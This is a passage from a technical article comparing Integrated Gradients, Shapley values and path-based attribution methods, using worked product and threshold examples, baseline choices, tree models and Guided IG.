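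In Mamba, splitting credit equally also beat treating the gate as a constant. The experiments don't support one rule for every network. Ignoring the gate works when the gate only lets a signal through, but fails when an important input acts by opening the gate.

Another problem with equal splitting is that credit for a product of more than two factors depends on how the network groups them. You et al. use the example of x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, the rule gives half of the 24 to x3 and splits the other half between x1 and x2, so the features get 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes x1·(x2·x3), they get 12, 6 and 6. IG with a baseline of zero gives each feature 8 in both cases.

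Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions. The choice of grouping is in effect a choice of path. A path method divides the credit into 6, 6 and 12 when x1 and x2 grow in proportion to √t and x3 grows in proportion to t, so that the product x1·x2 also grows in proportion to t.

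You et al. also found the problem in trained networks. They built two versions of a softmax-free attention network for recognising handwritten digits. The versions had the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The correlation between the two versions' attributions was 0.79 for AttnLRP and 1 for IG.

### Two thresholds

Some gates can only be open or closed. Suppose the output is 1 if x1 exceeds 0.3 and x2 exceeds 0.6, and 0 otherwise. The output is a product of two factors that each jump from 0 to 1, and it computes a logical AND. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x1 crosses its threshold at t = 0.3, but the output stays at 0 because x2 is still below 0.6. At t = 0.6, x2 crosses its threshold and the output jumps to 1, so x2 gets all the credit.

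If x2 ends at 3 instead of 1, it moves three times as fast and crosses at t = 0.2, before x1, so all the credit goes to x1. The output is still 1. The credit switches when x2 ends at 2, because both features then cross at t = 0.3. Raising the final value of x2 from 1.9 to 2.1 therefore moves all the credit from x2 to x1.

On the graph of factor values, the path runs along two edges of a square, so here IG gives the same result as a one-at-a-time path. The order depends on how far each feature ends up beyond its threshold. With a baseline of zero, a feature crosses its threshold when t equals the threshold divided by the feature's final value. At (1, 1), x1 is 3.3 times its threshold and x2 only 1.7 times, so x2 crosses last.

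That makes IG informative about which condition came closest to failing. It is misleading about which conditions were necessary, since the output would be 0 if either were missing. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2 whether x2 ends at 1 or at 3.

### Tree models and jumps

Decision trees consist entirely of thresholds. A tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number and follows the matching branch until it reaches a prediction. Most tree models used in practice add up the predictions of many trees.

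The usual way of calculating IG doesn't work for them. The gradient is 0 everywhere except at a jump, where it doesn't exist, so averaging it at 20 or 1,000 points gives every feature an attribution of 0. In the threshold example, the attributions then add up to 0 instead of 1, which a completeness check would reveal.

Estimating the slope from two nearby points can detect a jump but measures it badly. Suppose the output jumps by 1 somewhere along a line with 20 sample points, each representing 1/20 of its length, and the software estimates the slope at each point over a window 0.01 wide. If no window contains the jump, the total is 0. If one does, the estimated slope there is 1/0.01 = 100, and the total is 100/20 = 5.

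Hentschel (2026), in *TreeIG*, measured these errors. For a tree with five thresholds and a true change of 1, the estimate was 0 with 5 points, 1.155 with 20 or 100, and 1.008 with 1,000. For a house-price model made of many trees, the median error was 100% of the predicted change with 20 points, 445% with 200, and 86% with 1,000.

An exact calculation is possible because a straight line crosses only a finite number of thresholds. Hentschel's method works as follows:

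1. For each threshold in a tree, calculate when the line crosses it, if it does.
2. Ignore the crossing if the tree wouldn't reach that comparison at that moment.
3. At each remaining crossing, credit the feature with the prediction just after it minus the prediction just before it.

The jumps add up exactly to the total change. In an AND, the first crossing produces no jump, so the feature that crosses its threshold second gets all the credit. Hentschel also describes a version that needs no access to the tree. It looks for jumps along the line, then moves one feature at a time across each short interval that contains a jump. If an interval contains both crossings of an AND, neither feature alone changes the prediction, so the method has to divide the interval further.

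A large tree ensemble can produce smooth attributions even though credit within each tree is all-or-nothing. Hentschel trained trees to imitate sin(x1) + x2²/2 + 0.75·x1·x2, whose exact IG attributions are known and split the product term equally between the two features. With five single-threshold trees, the correlations with the exact attributions were 0.81 for x1 and 0.70 for x2. With 200 deeper trees, both were 0.99. In this larger model, the IG path crossed 140 thresholds on average, and each crossing contributed only a small part of the total.

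Real systems often mix trees with neural networks. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) developed *Generalized Integrated Gradients* for such mixtures at ZestFinance, which builds lending models. US lenders have to explain decisions they base on models. Along the line, the method separates the smooth changes from the jumps, applies ordinary IG to the smooth part and adds the credit for each jump.

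Jumps need extra care when the line crosses several thresholds at once, as in the AND example when x2 ends at 2. Merrill and colleagues note that if the jumps are replaced with steep slopes, different slopes divide the credit differently. They add axioms to those of IG and prove that only one division satisfies them all. This division uses the Shapley weights at the crossing point, so it splits the credit for an AND equally. Hentschel considers no rule canonical for ties but regards averaging over the possible orders as more principled than a fixed convention. For two features in an AND, this average also gives each 1/2.

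### The minimum as a logical AND

The function min(x1, x2) also computes AND for inputs of 0 and 1, but it has no jumps. Sundararajan and colleagues use it to show that IG and the Shapley value can disagree. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x1 = t and x2 = 3t. After the start, x1 is always smaller, so a small change in x2 doesn't affect the output. IG therefore gives x1 a credit of 1 and x2 a credit of 0. On a path that changes one feature at a time, the feature that changes last gets the full credit of 1. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so it gives each feature 1/2.

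A workshop with one frame and three pairs of wheels can build one bicycle. IG gives all the credit to the frame, because frames are the bottleneck at every point along its path. This is useful for deciding what to order next. But the workshop couldn't build anything without wheels, so the Shapley value gives them credit too. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

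For min(x1, x2), IG again gives all the credit to the feature with the smaller final value. If x2 ends at 0.9 instead of 3, it gets the whole output of 0.9. Green's theorem explains why IG doesn't split the credit when the final values differ. The two features interact only on the diagonal where x1 equals x2, and elsewhere one of them has no effect. All paths from (0, 0) to (1, 3) that stay on the side where x2 is larger therefore give the same attributions. If the features end at equal values, the straight line runs along the diagonal, where the partial derivatives don't exist, so equal division is the natural convention.

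### Does behaviour between data points count?

The function x1²·x2, like x1¹⁰⁰·x2, equals x1·x2 when each input is 0 or 1, but IG divides credit differently for x1²·x2 than for x1·x2. Many other formulas compute AND on these inputs, including a single ReLU unit, max(0, x1 + 2·x2 − 2). The table compares the attributions for four of them, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1).

| Function | Output at (0.5, 0.5) | IG: x1 | IG: x2 |
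|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | 0.25 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1²·x2 | 0.125 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| max(0, x1 + 2·x2 − 2) | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 if x1 > 0.3 and x2 > 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley value is 1/2 for each feature in every row, because all four functions agree at the corners.

If the features are pixel brightnesses or drug doses, IG's sensitivity to values between the corners is a reason to prefer it. An input of (0.5, 0.5) can then occur, and the models' predictions for it range from 0 to 0.25. A method that ignored those differences would discard part of what the model has learned.

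For yes-or-no features, training data contain no values such as 0.5, so they give no reason to prefer one row of the table over another. Two networks could make identical predictions for every possible case and still get different IG attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues object to this kind of difference when they defend implementation invariance. They argue that training can arrive at different weights for accidental reasons, such as the starting values, and that this shouldn't change the attributions. Their axiom applies only to networks that agree on every input, and no two of the four functions above agree on every input between 0 and 1. The axiom would cover them if it considered only inputs that can occur.

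When a tree computes the AND of two yes-or-no features, the credit each feature gets depends on the tree's thresholds. Thresholds of 0.4 for x1 and 0.5 for x2 give all the credit to x2, swapping them gives it all to x1, and setting both to 0.5 makes the features tie. The training data can't determine which of these is right because, as Hentschel notes, any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the data in the same way. Hentschel argues that intermediate values therefore matter less for trees than for smooth models, which is true of a tree with one such feature but not of an AND of two.

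Text models have a similar problem. They represent each word as a list of numbers, and IG usually moves those numbers in a straight line from a baseline such as all zeros. The points in between don't correspond to any words, so the gradients there may reflect how the network behaves on inputs it wasn't trained on.

The Shapley value can have the same problem, because its corners can also lie far from the training data, as in the experiment by Ward and colleagues. If x1 and x2 are always both 0 or both 1 in the data, then x1 alone predicts as well as x1·x2. The Shapley value and IG both give x1 all the credit if the function is x1 and half if it is x1·x2, and the data don't determine which function is right.

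The better method is therefore the one that evaluates the model at more realistic unobserved inputs. When features are yes-or-no and occur in every combination, only the corners are real cases, which favours the Shapley value. When features are continuous and tend to rise and fall together, the straight line usually stays closer to real cases, which favours IG.

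## One product under different baselines

IG and the Shapley value both use a baseline, and changing it can change the attributions completely. The examples in this section vary only the baseline, keeping the model x1·x2, the input (2, 3) and a straight path. For this model, IG and the Shapley value give the same attributions from every baseline, so the results apply to both.

As in the earlier revenue example, IG credits each feature with its own change times the average of the other feature's baseline and final values:

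A1 = d1·(b2 + x2)/2 and A2 = d2·(b1 + x1)/2

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Change to divide | Joint term | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| (−2, −3) | 6 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The baselines (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both leave 7 units of credit to divide, but the feature that gets more credit under one baseline gets less under the other. With the baseline (−2, −3), each feature's gains and losses cancel, so both features get zero credit, as they did between (−1, −1) and (1, 1).

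Rearranging the formulas separates the size of the total from its division:

A1 = [f(x) − f(b)]/2 + s and A2 = [f(x) − f(b)]/2 − s, where s = (x1·b2 − x2·b1)/2

The first part depends only on the output at the baseline. The shift s depends on the baseline's position. It is −2.5 for the baseline (1, −1) and +2.5 for (−1, 1), and it is zero only if the baseline is a multiple of the input, as (0, 0) and (−2, −3) are.

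### Moving the baseline and changing the path

Changing the path changes only how the joint term is divided between x1 and x2. With a baseline of (1, 1), the joint term is 2, so the attribution to x1 is between 1 and 3 on every monotone path.

Changing the baseline changes the quantities being divided. With a baseline of (0, 0), all 6 units of output are joint. If the baseline moves to (1, 1), 1 unit is already present there, 3 belong to the strips (the parts that come from changing one feature alone), and only 2 are joint.

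Moving the baseline can therefore produce results that no monotone path from the original baseline could. From (1, −1), the strips are −1 for x1 and 4 for x2, and the joint term is 4. Even if x1 moves last and gets the whole joint term, its credit is only 3, while x2 gets 4. On the straight line from (−1, 1), x1 gets 6 and x2 gets 1.

### Does a near-zero output settle the division?

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline at which the output is close to zero. For x1·x2, every baseline of the form (0, b2) has an output of exactly zero. The change to divide is always 6, but the attributions are

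A1 = 3 + b2 and A2 = 3 − b2

With b2 = 0, each feature gets 3. With b2 = 3, x1 gets all 6, and with b2 = −3, x2 gets all 6. With b2 = 5, x1 gets 8 and x2 gets −2. Changing b2 can produce any division of the 6 units, so the advice fixes only the total.

For b2 between 0 and 3, choosing one of these baselines amounts to choosing a path from (0, 0). Suppose x2 first moves from 0 to b2 while x1 stays at 0. The product stays at zero, so neither feature gets any credit for this step. If both features then move in a straight line to (2, 3), the total attributions are the same as for IG from (0, b2).

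In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero output and also conveys a complete absence of signal. They warn that someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that a network gives it a score of zero for "elephant". If that picture were the baseline, the attributions could reflect its artificial changes rather than the picture being explained. A black image and an image of random noise both convey an absence of signal, though a black baseline may show edges more cleanly. For text, they use a vector of zeros, which isn't a valid input but works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

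If zero means absence for both features, this extra condition selects (0, 0) as the baseline for the product. That is reasonable when the features are an item count and a unit price. It makes less sense for an exchange rate, which has no natural state of absence, or for a temperature, where zero means something different in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

A baseline can also represent indecision instead of absence. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) recommends a baseline on the decision boundary, where a classifier gives two classes equal probability, that is also within the range of the data and as close as possible to the input. In experiments on synthetic data, including 2,500 simulated brain images, such baselines gave only positive attributions, while other baselines gave both positive and negative ones. This result largely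 follows from the choice of baseline. The shortest line from the boundary to the input starts in the direction of the gradient, so each feature initially moves in the direction that raises the output.

The rule usually selects a single baseline, but on a product the choice depends on the units. Suppose a classifier decides by the sign of x1·x2, so its boundary is the two axes, and the data cover the whole area. The boundary point nearest to (2, 3) is (0, 3), which gives x1 all 6 units of credit. If x1 is recorded in units half as large, its value is 4 instead of 2. The nearest boundary point is then (4, 0), and x2 gets all the credit. Changing the units doesn't affect IG if the baseline is converted too, but here the rule selects a different baseline.

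### A feature that equals its baseline

With the baseline (2, 0), IG gives x1 nothing and x2 all 6 units. The output still depends on x1, since setting it to zero would reduce the product from 6 to 0. But x1 is 2 at both ends of the line, so IG multiplies its average derivative by a change of zero. x1 gets zero on every other monotone path too, because it would have to reverse direction to leave 2 and return.

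For images, a black baseline gives black pixels no credit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* gives the example of a network that recognises a blackbird, where the black pixels may be the ones that matter. The model (1 − x1)·x2 shows the same problem in a small product. If 0 is black and 1 is white, it detects a dark pixel next to a bright one, and its output at (0, 1) is 1.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Dark pixel x1 | Bright pixel x2 |
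|---|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White, (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two results | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both baselines are blank images with an output of zero, but each assigns all the credit to a different pixel. A TensorFlow tutorial recommends averaging the results from the black and white baselines, which works well here because the two errors are equal and opposite.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article on image networks, also shows that with a baseline of any constant colour, pixels of that colour get no credit. Setting each baseline pixel as far as possible from its actual value ensures that every pixel differs from the baseline. But that baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so it no longer represents missing information. The article also points out that a feature equal to its baseline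 value should get no credit if that value really does represent a missing feature.

Features close to their baseline have a milder form of the problem. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection whose equations contain products of variables. The system's states form two lobes, and near the centre a small disturbance can determine which lobe comes next. The network's gradients are largest there, but IG gives all three variables little credit when the baseline is the system's average state. The gradients measure how a small change in the variables would affect the forecast, while IG divides the difference between the forecast and the network's output for the average state.

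### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients averages IG attributions over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data. In practice, each sample combines a random baseline with a random point on the line from that baseline to the input.

For a product, the average has a simple formula. Let the baseline features have means m1 and m2 and covariance C, which measures how far they tend to rise and fall together. Multiplying out the attribution to x1 gives

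A1 = (x1·x2 + x1·b2 − b1·x2 − b1·b2)/2

Averaging replaces b1 with m1 and b2 with m2. The average of b1·b2, however, is m1·m2 + C, so

average A1 = (x1 − m1)·(m2 + x2)/2 − C/2

average A2 = (x2 − m2)·(m1 + x1)/2 − C/2

If the features are independent, the covariance C is zero and expected gradients gives the same result as IG from the mean. If they are correlated, each attribution falls by C/2, which is a rise when C is negative. The examples below all have a mean of (1, 1).

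| Equally likely baselines | Covariance | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (2, 2) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| (0, 2) and (2, 0) | −1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| All four points | 0 | 2 | 3 |

A positive covariance raises the average output at the baselines, which leaves less change to divide between the features. The reduction is split equally, so the difference between their attributions stays at 1 in every row. An input equal to the average baseline can therefore get nonzero attributions. With the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 2), the input (1, 1) has an output of 1, while the average baseline output is 2, so each feature gets −1/2.

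When a factor repeats, expected gradients can differ from IG with the mean as baseline, even if the features are independent. For f = x1², which has only one feature, the expected gradients attribution is lower than the IG attribution by the variance of x1.

Averaging over baselines can also hide disagreement between them. From (0, 2), x1 gets 5 and x2 gets 1, but from (2, 0), x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 6. The averages, 2.5 and 3.5, give x2 slightly more credit, but neither baseline alone gives a split that close to even.

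Averaging also requires choosing which baselines to include. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) weights each baseline based on a fitness score instead of counting all equally. For x1·x2, such weights change the means and the covariance, but the formulas stay the same. *FRInGe* (2026) cites particle physics research in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline. Background events are a natural comparison group there.

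### Experiments with different baselines

The 2020 article compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that an image network had classified correctly. One test replaced the most-credited pixels with either average values or a blurred copy of the photograph, and measured how fast the network's score for the correct class fell. Baselines drawn from the training data and from random noise were among the best. A blurred baseline did equally well when the test also blurred the pixels. Another test replaced a box around the centre of the credited area. All the baselines scored about the same on that test, only slightly above random attributions.

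*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* didn't name a best baseline. Replacing pixels to test a baseline creates images unlike those the network has seen, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because important pixels are missing. The result for blurring raises a further problem, because anyone running a test also has to choose what a missing pixel looks like, and the test may favour a baseline that uses the same choice.

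Newer results suggest that the baseline can matter as much as the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces a path that adds an image's broad structure before its details. It compares this path with IG on 500 photographs by adding and removing pixels in order of their credit and scoring the difference in the network's confidence, where higher scores are better.

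| Baseline | IG | Spectral path |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.156 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.325 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.304 | 0.314 |

The new path scores more than twice as high as the straight line from a black baseline but only 0.010 higher from a blurred one, so most of its apparent advantage depends on starting from black. Black is a common baseline for such comparisons, and Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) follow this standard practice when they compare path methods on image networks in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*.

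Medical images allow a different test because doctors can mark the diseased area. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) applied IG to chest X-rays, brain scans and pressure recordings from the oesophagus. As baselines, they used several standard choices and an artificial healthy version of each patient's own image. They generated the healthy versions with a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder (VAE). The table gives the share of attribution that fell outside the marked area, so lower is better.

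| Baseline | Pressure recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| All ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred image | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 training images (expected gradients) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Average healthy image | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Healthy version (diffusion) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Healthy version (VAE) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

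Healthy versions make the best baselines overall, although a blurred baseline matches or slightly beats one of them on chest X-rays. The ranking of the standard baselines varies across datasets. The all-zeros baseline is the best of them on brain scans but among the worst on chest X-rays.

The pressure recordings show why zero can be a poor baseline. In these recordings, low pressure means the normal contractions of the oesophagus are missing, which is a sign of disease. A zero baseline is close to these low values, so it suppresses credit where the disease is.

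The test partly favours healthy versions by design, because they should differ from the patient's image only where there is disease, and a pixel that doesn't change gets no credit. But this doesn't explain the whole result. The plain difference between the two images, which doesn't use the classifier, put 87% to 97% of its total outside the marked area, which is worse than IG with the same baselines.

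A more serious difficulty is that a classifier may rely on something outside the marked area. If an X-ray classifier had learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner, and the healthy version kept the label, IG would give the label no credit. The map would look medically sensible but hide the classifier's mistake. When Geiger and colleagues restricted credit to the marked areas and then replaced the pixels with the most credit, the classifier's confidence didn't fall quickly on any dataset. They couldn't tell whether the classifier was using other parts of the image or reacting to the unnatural replacements.

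### Absence, a typical case or a contrast

The baselines in these experiments represent different things. The original idea of a baseline as absence suits features that can be missing, such as items in a shopping basket, but is harder to apply when zero has its own meaning. The 2020 article gives the example of blood sugar, where a level of zero would be fatal. Geiger and colleagues respond by defining absence more strictly, as a plausible image that is close to the patient's own but lacks the signs of disease.

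If the baseline is a typical case, such as the mean of the data, the attributions show what makes the input unusual. A feature near its average gets little credit, which is often what the user wants. However, the average may be a state that never occurs. If the data contain only (0, 0) and (2, 2), their mean is (1, 1), which the model was not trained on. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* raises this concern about weather and climate models with many variables, and adds that a line between two realistic states can also pass through unrealistic ones.

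Under the third view, the user chooses the baseline for its contrast with the input. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network on climate simulations to take a map of one year's temperatures and estimate the global average without that year's natural fluctuations. For a simulated map of 2022, the network estimated 15.4°C, and they explained this same estimate against four baselines.

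| Baseline map | Network's estimate | Change to divide | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Why isn't the estimate 0°C? |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | What made 2022 warmer than the past? |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | What made 2022 cooler than 2025? |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | What made 2022 cooler than the future? |

With the zero baseline, IG gave most of the credit to a broad band on either side of the equator. With the 1850–1880 baseline, the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean were among the regions that stood out, and much of the deep tropics no longer did. Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, produced almost the same map as IG for each baseline, so the choice of baseline mattered far more here than the choice of method. Mamalakis and colleagues think the methods agreed because the network was small and the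 task nearly linear.

On the contrast view, the rows for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) can both be right, because they divide the same total of 7 but compare (2, 3) with different baselines. If a shop wants to know why its revenue differs from last year's, last year's price and sales are the right baseline, and the near-zero rule is irrelevant. Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline as a modelling choice that studies should report with their attributions.

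It is less clear whether this freedom extends to classifiers. Mamalakis and colleagues argue that one baseline with no signal should be enough, because the classes already supply the contrast. The medical results suggest otherwise, since using a healthy version of the same image as the baseline usually located disease better than using a blank or noisy one. In *IG2*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) see no consensus on the best baseline, and their method constructs the baseline and the path together.

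## Paths chosen by the model: Guided IG and its successors

IG² is one of several methods that replace IG's fixed straight line with a path that depends on the network, the training data or the layout of the input.

### Why researchers left the straight line

On photographs, IG often gives credit to scattered background pixels unrelated to the object. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces part of this noise to the path. In one of the paper's examples, the output hardly changes after the first 30% of the straight line, but the partial derivatives stay large. Suppose the output has a derivative of 5 with respect to one background pixel and −5 with respect to another, and both brighten at the same rate. Their effects on the output cancel, but the first pixel keeps gaining credit and the second keeps losing it. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that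 this noise accumulates because the gradients at different points tend to be similar. If the derivatives varied at random, each pixel's gains and losses would roughly cancel.

The line can also pass through unrealistic inputs, as it does for text and climate models. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) raises the same problem for models of genetic data. Rounding each point on the path to valid genotype values doesn't solve it, because there may still be no one with that combination of values.

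### The Guided IG algorithm

Guided IG starts at the baseline and moves the pixels with the least influence first:

1. Calculate the partial derivative for every pixel at the current point.
2. Leave out the pixels that already have their final values. From the rest, select the 10% whose derivatives are closest to zero.
3. Move the selected pixels towards their final values until the total distance left has fallen by a fixed amount. If they all arrive sooner, select the next 10%.
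4. Credit each pixel with its derivative times the distance it moved.
5. Repeat from step 1 until every pixel has its final value.

No pixel moves away from its final value, so the path is monotone. The method needs a similar amount of computation to IG, but it has to calculate the gradients for an image one after another because each step depends on the previous one.

The aim is to find the path that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the credits from each small step. In the example of the two background pixels, this sum grows while the output doesn't change. Finding the best path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Kapishnikov and colleagues approximate it by changing the features with the smallest derivatives at each point.

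### Guided IG on x1·x2

With only two features, the basic rule moves one at a time. From (1, 2) to (3, 4), the product x1·x2 rises from 2 to 12. At the baseline, the derivative is 2 with respect to x1 and 1 with respect to x2, so x2 moves first. The derivative with respect to x2 stays at 1 as x2 rises from 2 to 4, so x2 gets 2·1 = 2. The derivative with respect to x1 is then 4, so x1 gets 2·4 = 8 as it rises from 1 to 3. IG gives 6 to x1 and 4 to x2.

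The joint term is 2·2 = 4, and Guided IG gives all of it to x1. This is ordinary one-at-a-time credit, with the feature that has the smaller derivative moving first. When both factors are positive and rising, the larger one moves first and gets none of the joint term. Concentrating credit this way may help make an image's attributions look cleaner, but this product has no noise to remove. Every monotone path from (1, 2) to (3, 4) raises the output at every step, so the unsigned credits always total 10. Guided IG is meant to minimise this total, but the total is the same for all these paths, so the credits of 8 for x1 and 2 for x2 come entirely from the shortcut of ordering the features by derivative.

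Swapping the coordinates swaps the credits, so from (2, 1) to (4, 3), x1 gets 2 and x2 gets 8. Between these two cases, the larger credit shifts abruptly from x1 to x2. In the table below, x2 always goes from 2 to 4, and x1 rises by 2 from different starting values. Each cell gives the credit for x1 and then for x2.

| Baseline | Input | IG | Guided IG | Guided IG, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
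| (1, 2) | (3, 4) | 6, 4 | 8, 2 | 6.10, 3.90 |
| (1.9, 2) | (3.9, 4) | 6, 5.8 | 8, 3.8 | 6.10, 5.70 |
| (2, 2) | (4, 4) | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| (2.1, 2) | (4.1, 4) | 6, 6.2 | 4, 8.2 | 5.90, 6.30 |
| (3, 2) | (5, 4) | 6, 8 | 4, 10 | 5.90, 8.10 |

Raising x1's starting value from 1.9 to 2.1 cuts its credit from 8 to 4, a drop equal to the joint term. When the features start at the same value, their derivatives tie and they move together. Kapishnikov and colleagues use this to prove that Guided IG treats interchangeable features equally. The proof is correct, but when the product is rising, even the slightest difference between the features gives one of them the whole joint term.

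In the last column, the path must pass through anchors, which are points on the straight line. Twenty anchors divide the line into 21 segments, and Guided IG runs separately on each. Each segment has a joint term of (2/21)², so the 21 terms sum to 4/21, or about 0.19. The jump shrinks from 4 to 0.19, but only because the method has become almost the same as IG.

Unlike IG, Guided IG gives attributions that also depend on the features' units. Suppose x1 is a price that rises from $1 to $3 while sales rise from 2 to 4. With the price in dollars, the price gets $8 of the $10 in extra revenue and sales get $2. If the data record the price in cents, the derivative with respect to price is 100 times smaller, so the price moves first and gets $4, leaving $6 for sales. Pixels share a common scale, so the choice of units matters less for images than for tables of mixed quantities.

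Reversing the comparison also changes how Guided IG divides the credit. From (3, 4) back to (1, 2), IG gives x1 and x2 −6 and −4, the original credits with their signs changed, while Guided IG gives −4.5 and −5.5. On Guided IG's return path, x2 first falls to 3, where it equals x1. Both then fall together to 2, and x1 continues alone to 1.

### The cost in axioms

Guided IG keeps several of IG's properties, including completeness, implementation invariance and zero credit for a feature with no effect. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave open whether the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of each model's attributions.

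Guided IG's credits for a sum of two functions generally don't equal the sum of its credits for each function. Take f = x1·x2 and g = 3·x2, with the baseline at (1, 2) and the input at (3, 4). Guided IG gives x1 and x2 credits of 8 and 2 for f, and every path gives 0 and 6 for g, so the separate credits add up to 8 for each feature. But for f + g, the derivative at the baseline is 2 with respect to x1 and 1 + 3 = 4 with respect to x2. Because x1 has the smaller derivative, it moves first and gets 4, while x2 gets 12. Adding g has halved the credit for x1, even though g doesn't contain x1. IG gives 6 and 10 for f + g, which is the sum of its credits for f and g, because it uses the same path for all three functions.

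Because Guided IG isn't linear, a bank that averages the outputs of two models can't explain the result by averaging their Guided IG attributions. Dividing a function into Taylor terms and adding up the credit for each doesn't work either. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that linearity and three other conditions that Guided IG does meet allow only averages over monotone paths that are the same for every model.

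A method can also lose linearity by changing how it divides each step instead of changing the path. Myana and colleagues describe a family of methods that divide every small change in output using weights based on the gradient. When all features move equally far, IG's weights are proportional to the derivatives. Important Direction Gradient Integration squares the derivatives instead. On the straight line from (1, 2) to (3, 4), it gives 6.91 to x1 and 3.09 to x2. It favours the feature with the larger derivative, as Guided IG does here, and it isn't linear.

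### Methods that also replace the baseline

IG² starts from the input and searches for a baseline. It takes a reference from another class, such as a photograph of a different object, and changes the input by gradient descent until the network represents the two similarly. The final point of the search becomes the baseline, and the integral follows the same steps back to the input. Zhuo and Ge prove that IG² satisfies completeness and three other axioms, but linearity isn't among them.

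This method can be tried on x1·x2 at (2, 3), with the output as the network's representation and (0, 0) as the reference. Steepest descent keeps x2² − x1² equal to 5, so with very small steps the search reaches an output of zero at (0, 2.24) rather than (0, 0). Integrating the gradient along this path back to (2, 3) gives x1 a credit of 5.01 and x2 0.99, whereas IG from (0, 0) gives 3 to each. A straight line from (0, 2.24) would give 5.24 and 0.76, so the new baseline causes the shift towards x1, and the curved path slightly reduces it.

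Blur IG starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Zhuo and Ge point out that the method works only for images. In an image of two pixels with values 2 and 3, complete blurring sets both to 2.5. Sharpening lowers the first pixel and raises the second. Their product falls from 6.25 to 6, and the credits are −1.375 and 1.125. Because the blurred copy already has the right average brightness, the credits reflect the contrast between the pixels and not the output of 6.

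Local path integration keeps IG's straight paths but draws several baselines from images similar to the input. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues motivate it in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) with a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when neither feature exceeds 1 and 3·x1 + x2 when both do. From a baseline of zero, IG gives x1 and x2 credit of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5) but 10 and 6 at (4, 4), although x1 has three times the slope of x2 at both inputs. Nearby baselines give a credit ratio of 3 to 1 in both cases.

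On a product, the method averages IG over its baselines, as expected gradients does. A nearby baseline makes the joint term small. From (1.9, 2.9) to (2, 3), it contributes 0.01 to a total change of 0.49. But the attributions then explain only that change of 0.49 rather than the full output of 6. The method also finds similar images by comparing the network's outputs, which can be similar even when the inputs are not. For example, (6, 1) has the same product as (2, 3), but IG from (6, 1) to (2, 3) gives the two features −8 and 8.

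### Paths that follow the data or the image

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) tries to keep every intermediate image realistic. It trains a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a short list of numbers and reconstructs them, and follows the shortest route through that compressed space. The classifier does not affect the route, so two classifiers trained on the same data can share it, which preserves linearity. How the method divides credit for a product depends on the data. For example, if realistic inputs lay along the earlier curve x2 = 0.75·x1², the credits for x1 and x2 at (2, 3) would again be 2 and 4.

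*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* moves a probability distribution instead of a single input, narrowing it until it is concentrated on the actual values. The practical version treats the features as independent, so the expected value of x1·x2 is the product of the two averages, and the spread of the distribution makes no difference. The credit is again the area under a path, here the path of the averages.

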